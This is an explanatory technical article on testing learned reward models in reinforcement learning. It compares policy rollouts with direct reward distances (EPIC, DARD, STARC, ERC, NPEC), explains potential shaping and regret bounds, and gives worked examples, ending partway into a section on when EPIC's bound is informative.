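# Direct reward comparison versus policy training as tests of a learned reward model

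## Training a policy versus measuring the reward itself

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error, using a number called the reward that scores each step. For board games and simple simulated robots, a programmer can often write the reward as a formula. For many other tasks nobody knows how to write one, so researchers train a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that learns from demonstrations, preferences or labels to assign rewards to behaviour.

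Researchers can test a learned reward model by training a policy on it and observing how the policy behaves. This is slow, and if the policy behaves badly, the fault may lie in either the reward model or the policy training. Researchers can instead calculate the distance between the reward model and a reference reward, which requires no further training. This distance is useful to the extent that it predicts how a policy trained on the reward model would behave.

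### States, returns and regret

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent (the program that acts) is in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a new state s'. The triple (s, a, s') is a transition. The environment's dynamics fix the probability of each next state, and the reward function R(s, a, s') attaches a number to each transition. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the sum

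R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The return of a policy, G_R(π), is the average return of the trajectories it produces. An optimal policy is one with the highest G_R(π).

Now let R be the ground-truth reward, the one that really expresses the task, and let R̂ be a learned reward model. Write π_R and π_R̂ for policies that are optimal for each. The regret of relying on R̂ is

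G_R(π_R) − G_R(π_R̂).

Both terms use the ground truth. A regret of zero means that following the learned reward cost nothing, however odd its numbers look.

### Where reward models come from

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey the main ways of learning a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so the method needs another rule for choosing among them. A common one, maximum entropy, treats the probability of a demonstrated trajectory as proportional to the exponential of its total reward and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. An adversarial variant, AIRL, trains a policy at the same time as the reward. The policy generates trajectories, and a classifier built from the reward is trained to distinguish them from the expert's.

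Preference learning asks people which of two trajectories they like better. The Bradley-Terry model turns those choices into a reward by assuming

P(τ₀ preferred to τ₁) = exp(R(τ₀)) / [exp(R(τ₀)) + exp(R(τ₁))],

where R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory. If the totals differ by 1, the better trajectory should win about 73% of the comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices actually recorded become as likely as possible. In the simplest case, regression, the researcher has a numerical reward label for every transition and fits the model to the labels. That mostly happens in benchmarks, where a known formula can supply them.

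Even unlimited data may leave the reward undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards each kind of data fails to separate. For instance, no number of demonstrations can distinguish two rewards that produce identical expert behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless for someone who only needs the optimal policy, provided every reward that fits the data leads to the same one.

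### The rollout method

The traditional test of a reward model goes back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call it the rollout method, a rollout being one run of a policy in its environment. It has four steps:

1. Fit the reward model to the demonstrations, preferences or labels.
2. Freeze the model and train a policy to maximise the reward it assigns.
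3. Run the trained policy and record its trajectories.
4. Score those trajectories with the ground-truth reward, where one exists, and average. Otherwise, watch them and judge.

Policy training is still commonly used to test learned rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests each repaired reward by training a new policy on it from scratch, over three random seeds, and reporting the mean return under the ground-truth reward. It also trains for more steps than were used during the repair, to see whether the reward withstands longer optimisation.

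The policy in step 2 needs to be a new one, not the one that preference learning and AIRL train alongside the reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, compared the two in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how much training the accompanying policy received while the reward was being learned, up to 8 million steps. At each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each. More training gave the accompanying policy a higher true return but gave the fresh policies a lower one. They suggest that a well-trained policy fills the preference data with good trajectories, so the reward model learns little about the poor behavior typical of a policy at the start of training. The trend was not clear in their small tabular environments, so it may not be general. Still, a good accompanying policy is weak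 evidence about the reward, so from here on the rollout method means training a fresh policy.

#### False negatives

A policy trained on a good learned reward can still perform badly, because reinforcement learning algorithms are unreliable and the training may have failed. Evaluating the reward by the policy's rollouts can then lead to rejecting a good reward, which Gleave and colleagues class as a false negative. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) likewise point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that it is often unclear from bad rollouts alone whether the reward or the optimiser was at fault. Yu and colleagues add that rollout-based scores vary with the choice of algorithm and with randomness in the environment.

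To tell whether a poor result comes from the reward or the optimiser, the tester can run the same optimiser on the ground-truth reward as a control. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) does this with a planner, which searches over possible actions, in place of a trained policy. On three tasks, including opening a drawer, the gap between the learned and perfect scorers appeared from the first step and grew to between 590 and 720 points under the hardest search, so the learned scorers were at fault on those tasks. The control requires still more optimisation.

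#### False positives

A policy can also do well in testing when the learned reward is wrong, and this error is harder to catch. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. In the test environment the agent goes to A, so its regret is zero. If it is then deployed where it can't reach A, the same reward leads it to C, which the user likes least. More rollouts in the test environment would not have exposed the mistake, because an optimal policy there never has to choose between B and C.

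Michaud and colleagues found a fault of this sort in a trained reward model. Their environment was a small grid, seen as a greyscale image, in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block that starts in one of two corners. They trained the reward model by regression on an expert's transitions. A correct model would check whether the agent now covers a goal block. By examining which pixels affected the output and then editing images by hand, they found that the network had instead learned to output 1 if no goal block is visible and 0 otherwise. The two rules agree on the expert's transitions because the agent hides the block by standing on it. When the researchers deleted the goal from the image, the model's output was close to 1.

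Michaud and colleagues then placed goals in both corners at once, so that one goal stayed visible after the agent had reached the other. The model's outputs were now badly wrong. Yet policies trained on it earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the correct reward, in both the old grid and the new one, so a rollout test would have passed the model in both. They point out that the model would fail such a test if the grid contained an object that removes all the goal blocks when touched. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero. They did not build that environment, but the prediction follows from the rule they had found.

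### What a direct comparison needs

Direct comparison measures how much two reward functions differ without training a policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives two reasons for this approach. Training any policy in the paper's environments takes a lot of resources, and a policy's performance reflects only the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, while a direct comparison can also cover how the two reward functions rank the others. In the A, B, C case, the error is in the ranking of those other trajectories.

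Comparing rewards directly requires a reference reward. Benchmarks usually have one by construction. Where evaluating the true reward is expensive, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a proxy on a large body of human data and measuring other models against it. Finding a reference is harder outside benchmarks because, as Michaud and colleagues point out, people resort to reward learning when they cannot write down the ground truth. This is the case for the reward models used to train language models. Without a reference, one can still measure the distances among several learned models and look for clusters, on the reasoning that methods that independently arrive at similar rewards are more likely to be right. Such agreement is suggestive at best, since methods trained on similar data can share an error.

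The comparison also needs a coverage distribution, which sets how much each transition counts. This choice can decide the result. If the distribution contains only journeys to A, the reward that ranks the destinations A, B, C will look identical to the one that ranks them A, C, B. The conference slides for *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* give the rule of thumb that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. Broad coverage gives weight to transitions that may never happen, such as a robot jumping across the room in one step. The paper recommends broad coverage of plausible transitions, which in practice can mean mixing transitions from an expert with transitions from a random policy. Rollout tests also have a coverage distribution, but nobody chooses it, because it consists of the transitions the trained policy happens to visit.

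Finally, the distance must not count differences that cannot affect behaviour. Doubling every reward doubles every return and changes no decision, but subtracting the two reward functions and averaging the gap would give a large distance. Rescaling is easy to remove, but potential shaping, another change that doesn't affect behaviour, is much harder to see by eye.

### Potential shaping

Programmers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but the agent can learn to collect these rewards without ever reaching the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so riding forward and back earns 1 point per loop. Without discounting,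 looping forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it circled around its starting point.

The repair is to charge for going back what one pays for going forward. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each reward the discounted change in potential:

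R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example (γ = 1), the potential rises by 3 with each state on the way to the goal. Moving forward adds 3 points to the reward and moving back subtracts 3, so the total reward for a loop is still −2 points.

To see why this never changes the best policy, add up the extra terms along a trajectory, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

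The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. (For tasks that end, one sets the potential of the final states to zero.) That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so optimal policies stay optimal and the regret between any two policies doesn't change.

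Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition to the reward can make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment.

These results lead to the definition of equivalence that Gleave and colleagues use. Two rewards are equivalent if some positive number λ and some potential Φ give

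R_B(s, a, s') = λR_A(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every transition. Adding a constant c to all rewards is already included when γ is below 1, because a potential equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state produces it. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics and wherever the agent starts.

One can also define equivalence within a single, fixed environment, where it has two easily confused meanings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes rewards that put all policies in the same order from rewards that only share their optimal policies. The first implies the second, but not the reverse, as the agent with A, B and C shows. In practice, it is safer to preserve the whole order. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, and then the ranking of suboptimal policies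 matters.

A distance that treats equivalent rewards as the same must be zero for two rewards that differ only by scale and shaping, even though they are different functions. A metric cannot do this, because it is zero only for identical things. A pseudometric drops that condition but keeps the others: it is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The triangle inequality makes it possible to bound a learned model's distance from the ground truth without querying the ground truth again. If a proxy reward is within 0.05 of the ground truth and a learned model is within 0.10 of the proxy, the learned model is within 0.15 of the ground truth.

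The three main distances built on these ideas are EPIC (Gleave and colleagues), DARD (*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, 2022), and the STARC family (*STARC*, 2023).

### What "predicts" can mean

Researchers can test whether a smaller distance to the ground truth goes with a higher policy return by comparing several reward models for the same task. They calculate each model's distance to the ground truth over a chosen coverage distribution, then train a fresh policy on each model and measure that policy's return under the ground truth.

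Reward distances cannot perfectly predict how well trained policies perform, because the distances are designed to ignore shaping. Designers use shaping because it changes how quickly an algorithm learns, and Klassen notes that a well-chosen potential would make learning easy. Two equivalent rewards, at distance zero from each other, can therefore yield policies of quite different quality when training time is limited. A large distance also need not mean a low return. The grid model of Michaud and colleagues gave badly wrong outputs and still produced good policies.

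"Predicts" can also mean three different things, some harder to achieve than others. The easiest is using the distance to separate reward models that produce working policies from those that produce failures. Even a crude measure may do this when the gap is wide.

Researchers choosing between two decent reward models need to rank models of similar quality, which is harder. The measured distance has sampling error, and the return depends partly on chance because it comes from only a few training runs. A high correlation across a whole set of models does not show that similar models are ranked correctly. If three models are good and three are terrible, the correlation can be high even when the order within each group is no better than chance.

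A reward distance can also be used to predict return in a changed environment, such as one where a wall has moved or a surface has become slippery. Researchers calculate the distance with data from one environment and train the policy in the other. A rollout test can address this only by training again in the new environment, which may not exist yet.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward can give every policy the correct average return in one environment and still have any expected value in another, wherever the dynamics of the two differ. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, raising the reward for arriving in one by 10 and lowering it for the other by 10 leaves the average unchanged. Every policy has the same average return as before, and many kinds of training data cannot reveal the change. But if the dynamics change so that the action always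 leads to the state with the raised reward, its expected reward is 10 too high. Rollouts in the old environment cannot detect this error, however many one runs. A distance that compares the rewards transition by transition can detect it, provided its coverage distribution includes the transitions that will matter later.

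## How the EPIC, DARD and STARC distances are computed

EPIC, the earliest of the three distances, rewrites each of the two rewards in a standard form that contains no shaping, then measures how closely the standard forms correlate over a coverage distribution. DARD changes the rewriting step to use a model of the environment's dynamics. STARC also uses the dynamics, and it removes one more kind of difference, which cannot affect behaviour unless the dynamics change.

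### EPIC

Canonicalisation maps all rewards that differ only by shaping to one representative. Gleave and colleagues do this by adding three averages to the reward of each transition:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

The lower-case letters stand for the transition whose reward is being rewritten. A is a random action drawn from a distribution D_A, and S and S' are random states drawn independently from a distribution D_S. E is the average over these random draws.

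Suppose someone shapes R with a potential Φ. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers the reward of every transition out of s by 1. R(s, a, s') and the average E[R(s, A, S')] therefore both fall by 1, and the changes cancel because the formula subtracts the average. Raising Φ(s') by 1 adds γ to R(s, a, s') and lowers the average reward for leaving s' by 1. The formula multiplies that average by γ and adds it, so these changes cancel too. The last average, γE[R(S, A, S')], is the same for every transition and removes constant shifts.

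The averages also pick up the potentials of the random states. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, write out what is left after the cancellations:

γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')].

This is zero because S and S' have the same distribution. The argument does not depend on which states an action can reach, so EPIC can be computed without information about the dynamics.

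The shaping cancels whatever D_S and D_A are, but the choice affects how much damage a single wrong reward can do. Gleave and colleagues show that changing the reward of one transition (x, u, x') by λ changes the added averages by at most

λ(1 + γD_S(x)) D_A(u) D_S(x').

With 100 equally likely states, four equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, an error of 10 in one reward changes the added averages by at most about 0.025. If D_S put half its weight on x and half on x', the same error could change them by about 1.9. This is one reason to prefer broad distributions.

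Once both rewards are in canonical form, EPIC takes the Pearson distance between them,

√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is their correlation over transitions from the coverage distribution D. The distance is 0 when the two canonical rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Doubling one of the rewards or adding a constant to it makes no difference.

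D is usually a set of recorded transitions, in which s' did follow s. Canonicalisation instead pairs states at random, though people commonly take D_S and D_A from the states and actions in the same recordings. Gleave and colleagues allow the two stages to use different distributions, but *STARC* points out that some of EPIC's theoretical results then do not hold.

#### A two-state example

As an example, a world has two states, x and y, and the agent can move from either state to either state. γ is 0.5, and the reward is 1 for arriving at y and 0 for arriving at x. Shaping this reward with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2 adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the reward for moving from x to y, subtracts 2 from the reward for moving from y to x, and subtracts 1 from the reward for staying at y.

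| | xx | xy | yx | yy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Canonical form of both | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If all four transitions count equally, the original and shaped rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a raw Pearson distance of 0.38, which is substantial for two rewards that always have the same optimal policies.

To canonicalise the shaped reward, let D_S give each state a probability of one half. The average reward for leaving x is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, the average for leaving y is (−2 + 0)/2 = −1, and the overall average is 0. The canonical reward for going from x to y is therefore

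2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

For the original reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the same transition gives

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The other three transitions agree as well, so the EPIC distance is 0.

#### Path and Cliff

Gleave and colleagues designed two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid, Path and Cliff, that have the same optimal policy when the agent always moves in the intended direction. But the optimal policies differ when the agent is likely to slip in the wrong direction. Under Cliff, a slip from the middle row can lose the agent 4 points, so the best route runs along the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 to keep away from the edge.

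On the grid without slipping, someone using a rollout test could wrongly conclude that the two rewards are equivalent. Their EPIC distance is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. EPIC detects the difference because the coverage distribution gives the same weight to every action in every state, including moves that the shared optimal policy never makes.

The figure of 0.27 is not enough by itself to determine how much return the agent would lose by following the wrong reward. Estimating that loss requires a regret bound, which also depends on the size of the rewards and the coverage.

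### Two baselines: ERC and NPEC

No established method for comparing rewards directly existed when Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, so they built two simpler ones to test it against.

Episode return correlation (ERC) compares two rewards using whole trajectories. It is the Pearson distance between the returns of a set of trajectories under one reward and their returns under the other. Earlier researchers had plotted returns under one reward against returns under another, and ERC summarises such a plot as a single number. ERC is appealing because policies maximise returns.

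ERC works well if every trajectory starts in the same state. Shaping then changes the return of every long trajectory by the same constant, −Φ(s₀), which does not affect the Pearson distance. For short trajectories, the final state must also be fixed. If the start states vary, shaping adds a different amount for each start state, which can affect the distance.

In this example, two long trajectories start from state X and two from state Y, and the reward is shaped with a potential of 10 at X and 0 at Y. The opposite reward in the table reverses the original's ranking of the trajectories.

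| | First from X | Second from X | First from Y | Second from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Original return after shaping | −10 | −9 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite return | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposite return after shaping | −9 | −10 | 1 | 0 |

The ERC distance between the original reward and its own shaped version is 0.67, though it should be 0. Without shaping, the original and opposite rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, but with the same shaping added to both, they are only 0.10 apart. The agent cannot choose where it starts, yet the difference between the starts is much larger than the differences it can control. A larger potential at X would make the two opposite rewards look even closer.

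This also happened when Gleave and colleagues simulated an agent that accelerates left or right along a line, starting from varying states. ERC gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56.

Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) deals with shaping by searching for it. It starts from the ordinary L^p distance between two rewards,

(E[|R_A(S, A, S') − R_B(S, A, S')|^p])^(1/p),

which for p = 1 is just the average absolute gap. Instead of using R_A as it stands, NPEC looks through all the rewards equivalent to R_A for the one closest to R_B. Call this smallest gap U(R_A, R_B). Since it doubles whenever R_B doubles, NPEC divides it by the same quantity for a reward of zero:

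NPEC(R_A, R_B) = U(R_A, R_B) / U(0, R_B).

Rewards equivalent to zero contain only shaping, so the denominator measures what remains of R_B after removing as much shaping as possible. If nothing remains, Gleave and colleagues set NPEC to zero. Otherwise NPEC is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 when R_A comes no closer to R_B than a reward of zero does. If the search also covered rewards equivalent to R_B, the answer would always be 0, because one can shrink both rewards towards zero without changing any optimal policy.

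NPEC has the right invariances, but its value can differ between (R_A, R_B) and (R_B, R_A), so it is not a pseudometric. The search is also hard outside small environments, where gradient descent may stop before reaching the minimum. If it does, U(R_A, R_B) and U(0, R_B) are both too large, and their ratio can be too high or too low. EPIC avoids the search by computing the canonical form directly from a formula.

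### DARD

EPIC's averages include many transitions that can never happen. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent moves one cell at a time in four directions. Fewer than 400 transitions are possible, but there are at least 10,000 ways to combine a state, an action and any other state. A reward model that was not trained on jumps across the grid may assign them arbitrary rewards, which EPIC includes in its averages.

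*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* replaces the random next states with ones from a transition model, which may be a simulator or a neural network that predicts what follows an action. The formula for DARD's first stage is

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

Here S' is the state the transition model predicts after action A in s, and S'' is the state it predicts after A in s'. This is the only change from EPIC, which uses no transition model and draws all the random states from D_S. The actions should still cover the available range densely, since a policy may try many of them during training. The second stage is the same Pearson distance as before.

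The shaping cancels here too. A potential Φ contributes the following to the four terms, in order:

- γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
- γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s')
- −γΦ(S') + Φ(s)
- −γ²Φ(S'') + γΦ(S')

The Φ terms add up to zero. The first two averages remove Φ(s) and Φ(s') but introduce Φ(S') and Φ(S''), which the last term removes. The last term uses the reward for going from S' to S'', but S'' is a successor of s', so that transition may be impossible. The last term therefore stays slightly out of distribution even when the transition model is perfect.

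Suppose an agent on a line can move by at most 1 per step, and it moves from position 1 to position 2. S' then lies between 0 and 2, and S'' lies between 1 and 3. In the worst case, the last term uses the reward for a jump from 0 to 3. That jump is impossible, but both positions are close to the original transition, whereas EPIC would average over jumps between any two positions in the data.

The tradeoff is that DARD, unlike EPIC, depends on the environment's dynamics. If deployment makes new transitions possible, a distance based on the old transition model may miss differences between the rewards on those transitions. The DARD paper acknowledges that two rewards could justifiably be called different even if they disagree only on transitions that are impossible under the current dynamics. It defends DARD on the grounds that a learned reward model's values for such transitions are unreliable,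 and that the dynamics of many physical environments are unlikely to change much.

Nyanhongo and colleagues say that staying close to s and s' can also leave out useful context. Their variant, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses successors of s and s' as DARD does, but takes its last average over all recorded transitions, as EPIC does. This combination alone would leave some shaping, so they add four more averages to cancel it. SRRD is meant for datasets that contain only a small share of the possible transitions.

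### The 2022 framework and its criticisms

In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) criticised EPIC and DARD for having ad hoc designs, accounting for only some of the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged, and suffering from "serious pathologies in some settings". They proposed a general class of distances to address these faults, with EPIC as a special case. Gleave had also led the work on EPIC.

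All three later worked on *STARC*, which objects in detail to both distances. One objection to DARD concerns its last term, which depends on s and s' jointly. Potential shaping can only add one quantity that depends on s' and subtract one that depends on s. DARD's first stage therefore does more than remove shaping, and nobody has shown that the transformed reward still ranks policies in the same order. Applying the transformation a second time may change the reward again, which should not happen if the first pass produced a standard form.

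*STARC* also gives an example in which the DARD distance between two rewards is above zero because of impossible transitions. Three states form a ring, and every action moves the agent to the next state. Both rewards are zero for all three moves round the ring. For the impossible moves, one reward gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the opposite. No policy can ever receive these nonzero rewards.

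This example is weaker than it looks. *STARC* compares the rewards on pairs of states chosen independently, so its coverage distribution includes impossible moves. In the DARD experiments, the coverage distribution came from policies acting in the environment. With only real moves round the ring, both transformed rewards would be zero everywhere. In other environments, DARD's last term can still include impossible transitions, as it does on the line.

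### STARC

#### S'-redistribution

The change to a reward that EPIC and DARD fail to remove is S'-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average for that action. Formally, two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by S'-redistribution if

E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')]

for every state s and action a, where S' follows the environment's transition probabilities. Raising the reward for one of two equally likely outcomes by 10 and lowering the other by 10 is a change of this kind. Impossible outcomes have a probability of zero, so the definition allows any change at all to their rewards.

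In a fuller example, an agent chooses between two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Either button leads to state x or state y with equal probability. R₁ modifies this reward by adding 5 if the agent lands in y and subtracting 5 if it lands in x, while R₂ does the reverse. Under both R₁ and R₂, the expected reward is still 1 for the left button and 0 for the right, so every policy has the same expected return as before.

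When every combination of state, button and next state is weighted equally, the canonical forms of R₁ and R₂ have a correlation of −0.98, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.995 out of a maximum of 1. The DARD distance is the same because its transition model also makes both possible next states equally likely. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that, from any reward, S'-redistribution alone can produce a pair of rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. In the button example, raising the bonus above 5 moves the distance closer to 1.

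#### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

*STARC* defines a family of distances, all with the same three steps.

1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function c. The function may change a reward only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and it must give two rewards the same output exactly when they differ in no other way.
2. Normalise the result by dividing it by its size, n(c(R)). A common measure of size is the L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
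3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards. This can again use the L₂ norm, another norm such as L₁, or a measure that stays within fixed multiples of a norm, such as the angle between the two.

EPIC's Pearson distance is equivalent, up to a factor of one half, to the last two STARC steps, which normalise the canonical rewards and measure the distance between them. If two canonical rewards average zero and are scaled to length 1, the L₂ distance between them is √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is their correlation. The Pearson distance is half of this, √((1 − ρ)/2). A STARC distance that uses L₂ for both steps therefore runs from 0 to 2, while EPIC runs from 0 to 1, so their values are not directly comparable. EPIC does not meet the STARC definition only because its canonicalisation does not remove S'-redistribution.

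#### Value-Adjusted Levelling

*STARC* offers a simple canonicalisation function called Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')].

S' again follows the environment's transition probabilities. V^π(s) is the value of state s, the expected return under R of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy π. Any policy works if it stays fixed, and one that picks actions at random is a convenient choice. The result is the gain or loss from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

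The average over S' removes S'-redistribution because it keeps only the mean reward of each action. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers the value of every state s by Φ(s), just as it lowers the return of any long trajectory from s. Subtracting V^π(s) therefore adds back Φ(s), and adding γV^π(S') takes away γΦ(S'), which removes the shaping.

In the two-state example, suppose one action leads to x, the other leads to y, and π chooses between them at random. Under the original reward, the agent earns 0.5 per step on average, so both states have a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. The canonical reward for going from x to y is then 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Under the shaped reward, the values are 1 at x and −1 at y, and the canonical reward for the same move is 2 − 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. VAL produces (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) for both rewards, the same canonical form as EPIC. The two methods agree here because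 the random policy is equally likely to land in either state, as is EPIC's random choice of next state.

The two methods give different results for the button rewards. The bonuses of 5 average out, so with γ = 0.5, VAL turns both R₁ and R₂ into 0.5 for the left button and −0.5 for the right. The STARC distance between R₁ and R₂ is therefore 0.

Canonicalisation reduces a reward table with |S| × |A| × |S| entries to |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. With two states, x and y, and two actions, eight entries reduce to two numbers, which measure how much better one action is than the other at x and at y. Normalising then removes the overall scale, leaving only the relative sizes of these preferences.

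One alternative to VAL is to pick the reward with the smallest norm among all those that differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution. *STARC* proves that exactly one such reward exists for any weighted L₂ norm, and that this choice gives tighter regret bounds. For potential shaping alone, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) treats shaping like a gradient in physics and picks the reward with zero divergence as the representative.

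### What each distance treats as equal

The five distances ignore different things and need different information about the environment.

| Distance | Differences it ignores | Knowledge of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| ERC | Positive scale and constant shifts in return; shaping only if all long trajectories start in the same state | None beyond the recorded trajectories |
| NPEC | Positive scale and shaping | None |
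| EPIC | Positive scale and shaping | None |
| DARD | Positive scale and shaping | A transition model that gives next states for any state and action |
| STARC with VAL | Positive scale, shaping and S'-redistribution | Samples of next states, and the value of each state under one fixed policy |

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. On the grid without slipping, the distance between Path and Cliff would be zero only if they also ranked all suboptimal policies in the same order.

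VAL is less direct than the other methods because it needs values, which means estimating how well a fixed policy does under the reward, though not training a policy to maximise it. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider this somewhat at odds with the purpose of direct comparison, because estimating values can take about as much work as learning a policy.

The main disagreement is over whether a distance should ignore S'-redistribution. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* rejects EPIC because EPIC does not ignore it. Suppose two rewards, R₁ and R₂, lead to identical behaviour in an environment. A method that learns from behaviour in that environment must return the same answer for both. If R₁ and R₂ are nearly 1 apart under EPIC, then by the triangle inequality that answer is at least about 0.5 from one of them. EPIC would therefore assign a large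 worst-case error to every such method, including one that always recovers the right policy.

That argument assumes the dynamics stay fixed. If the left button began to lead always to x and the right button always to y, R₁ would give −4 for left and 5 for right, while R₂ would give 6 for left and −5 for right. The best choice would then be the right button under R₁ and the left button under R₂, a difference that EPIC's distance of 0.995 would have correctly signalled. The STARC distance of 0 would have been correct only for the original dynamics.

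*STARC* replies that anyone interested in a different environment can compute the distance with that environment's transition probabilities. This works if the environment already exists or someone can simulate it. If nobody can describe the change in advance, there is no transition function to use, and EPIC's independence of the dynamics is an advantage as long as the reward model's values for unfamiliar transitions are trustworthy. *STARC* also describes variants of its distances that don't use the dynamics but have weaker guarantees.

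## Regret theorems and exact tests in small random environments

A regret theorem bounds regret, or lost return, in terms of the distance between two rewards. An upper bound means that a small distance rules out a large regret, while a lower bound means that a large distance guarantees a large regret for at least some policies. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound for EPIC that holds for any environment dynamics. *STARC* proves both kinds of bound for its own distances, within one fixed environment. DARD was introduced without a regret theorem.

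### EPIC's upper bound

Let R be the ground truth, R̂ the learned reward, and π_R and π_R̂ their optimal policies. Write d for the EPIC distance between the two rewards. If there are finitely many states and actions, then

G_R(π_R) − G_R(π_R̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ d / (1 − γ).

‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the reward: square the reward of every transition, average the squares over the coverage distribution and take the square root. K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. It is the smallest number for which

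K × (coverage weight of a transition) ≥ (probability that the policy makes that transition at step t)

for every transition, every step t and both policies. If a policy makes some move with probability 0.5 at some step, and the coverage distribution gives that move a weight of 0.01, then K is at least 50.

The proof has three steps, which also explain the 16.

1. Canonicalise both rewards and scale each to a root mean square of 1. The EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square gap between the results. An average absolute gap never exceeds a root-mean-square gap, so it is at most 2d.
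2. At any step, a policy makes no transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution includes it. Its average gap per step is therefore at most 2Kd, and its returns under the two scaled rewards differ by at most 2Kd/(1 − γ). Since π_R̂ is the best policy under R̂, the regret is at most this difference for π_R plus the same difference for π_R̂, which makes 4Kd/(1 − γ).
3. Return to the original scale by multiplying by the size of the canonical reward. Canonicalisation adds three averages to R, none of them larger in root mean square than R itself, so the canonical reward is at most four times the size of R. Four times four gives 16.

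#### When the bound is informative

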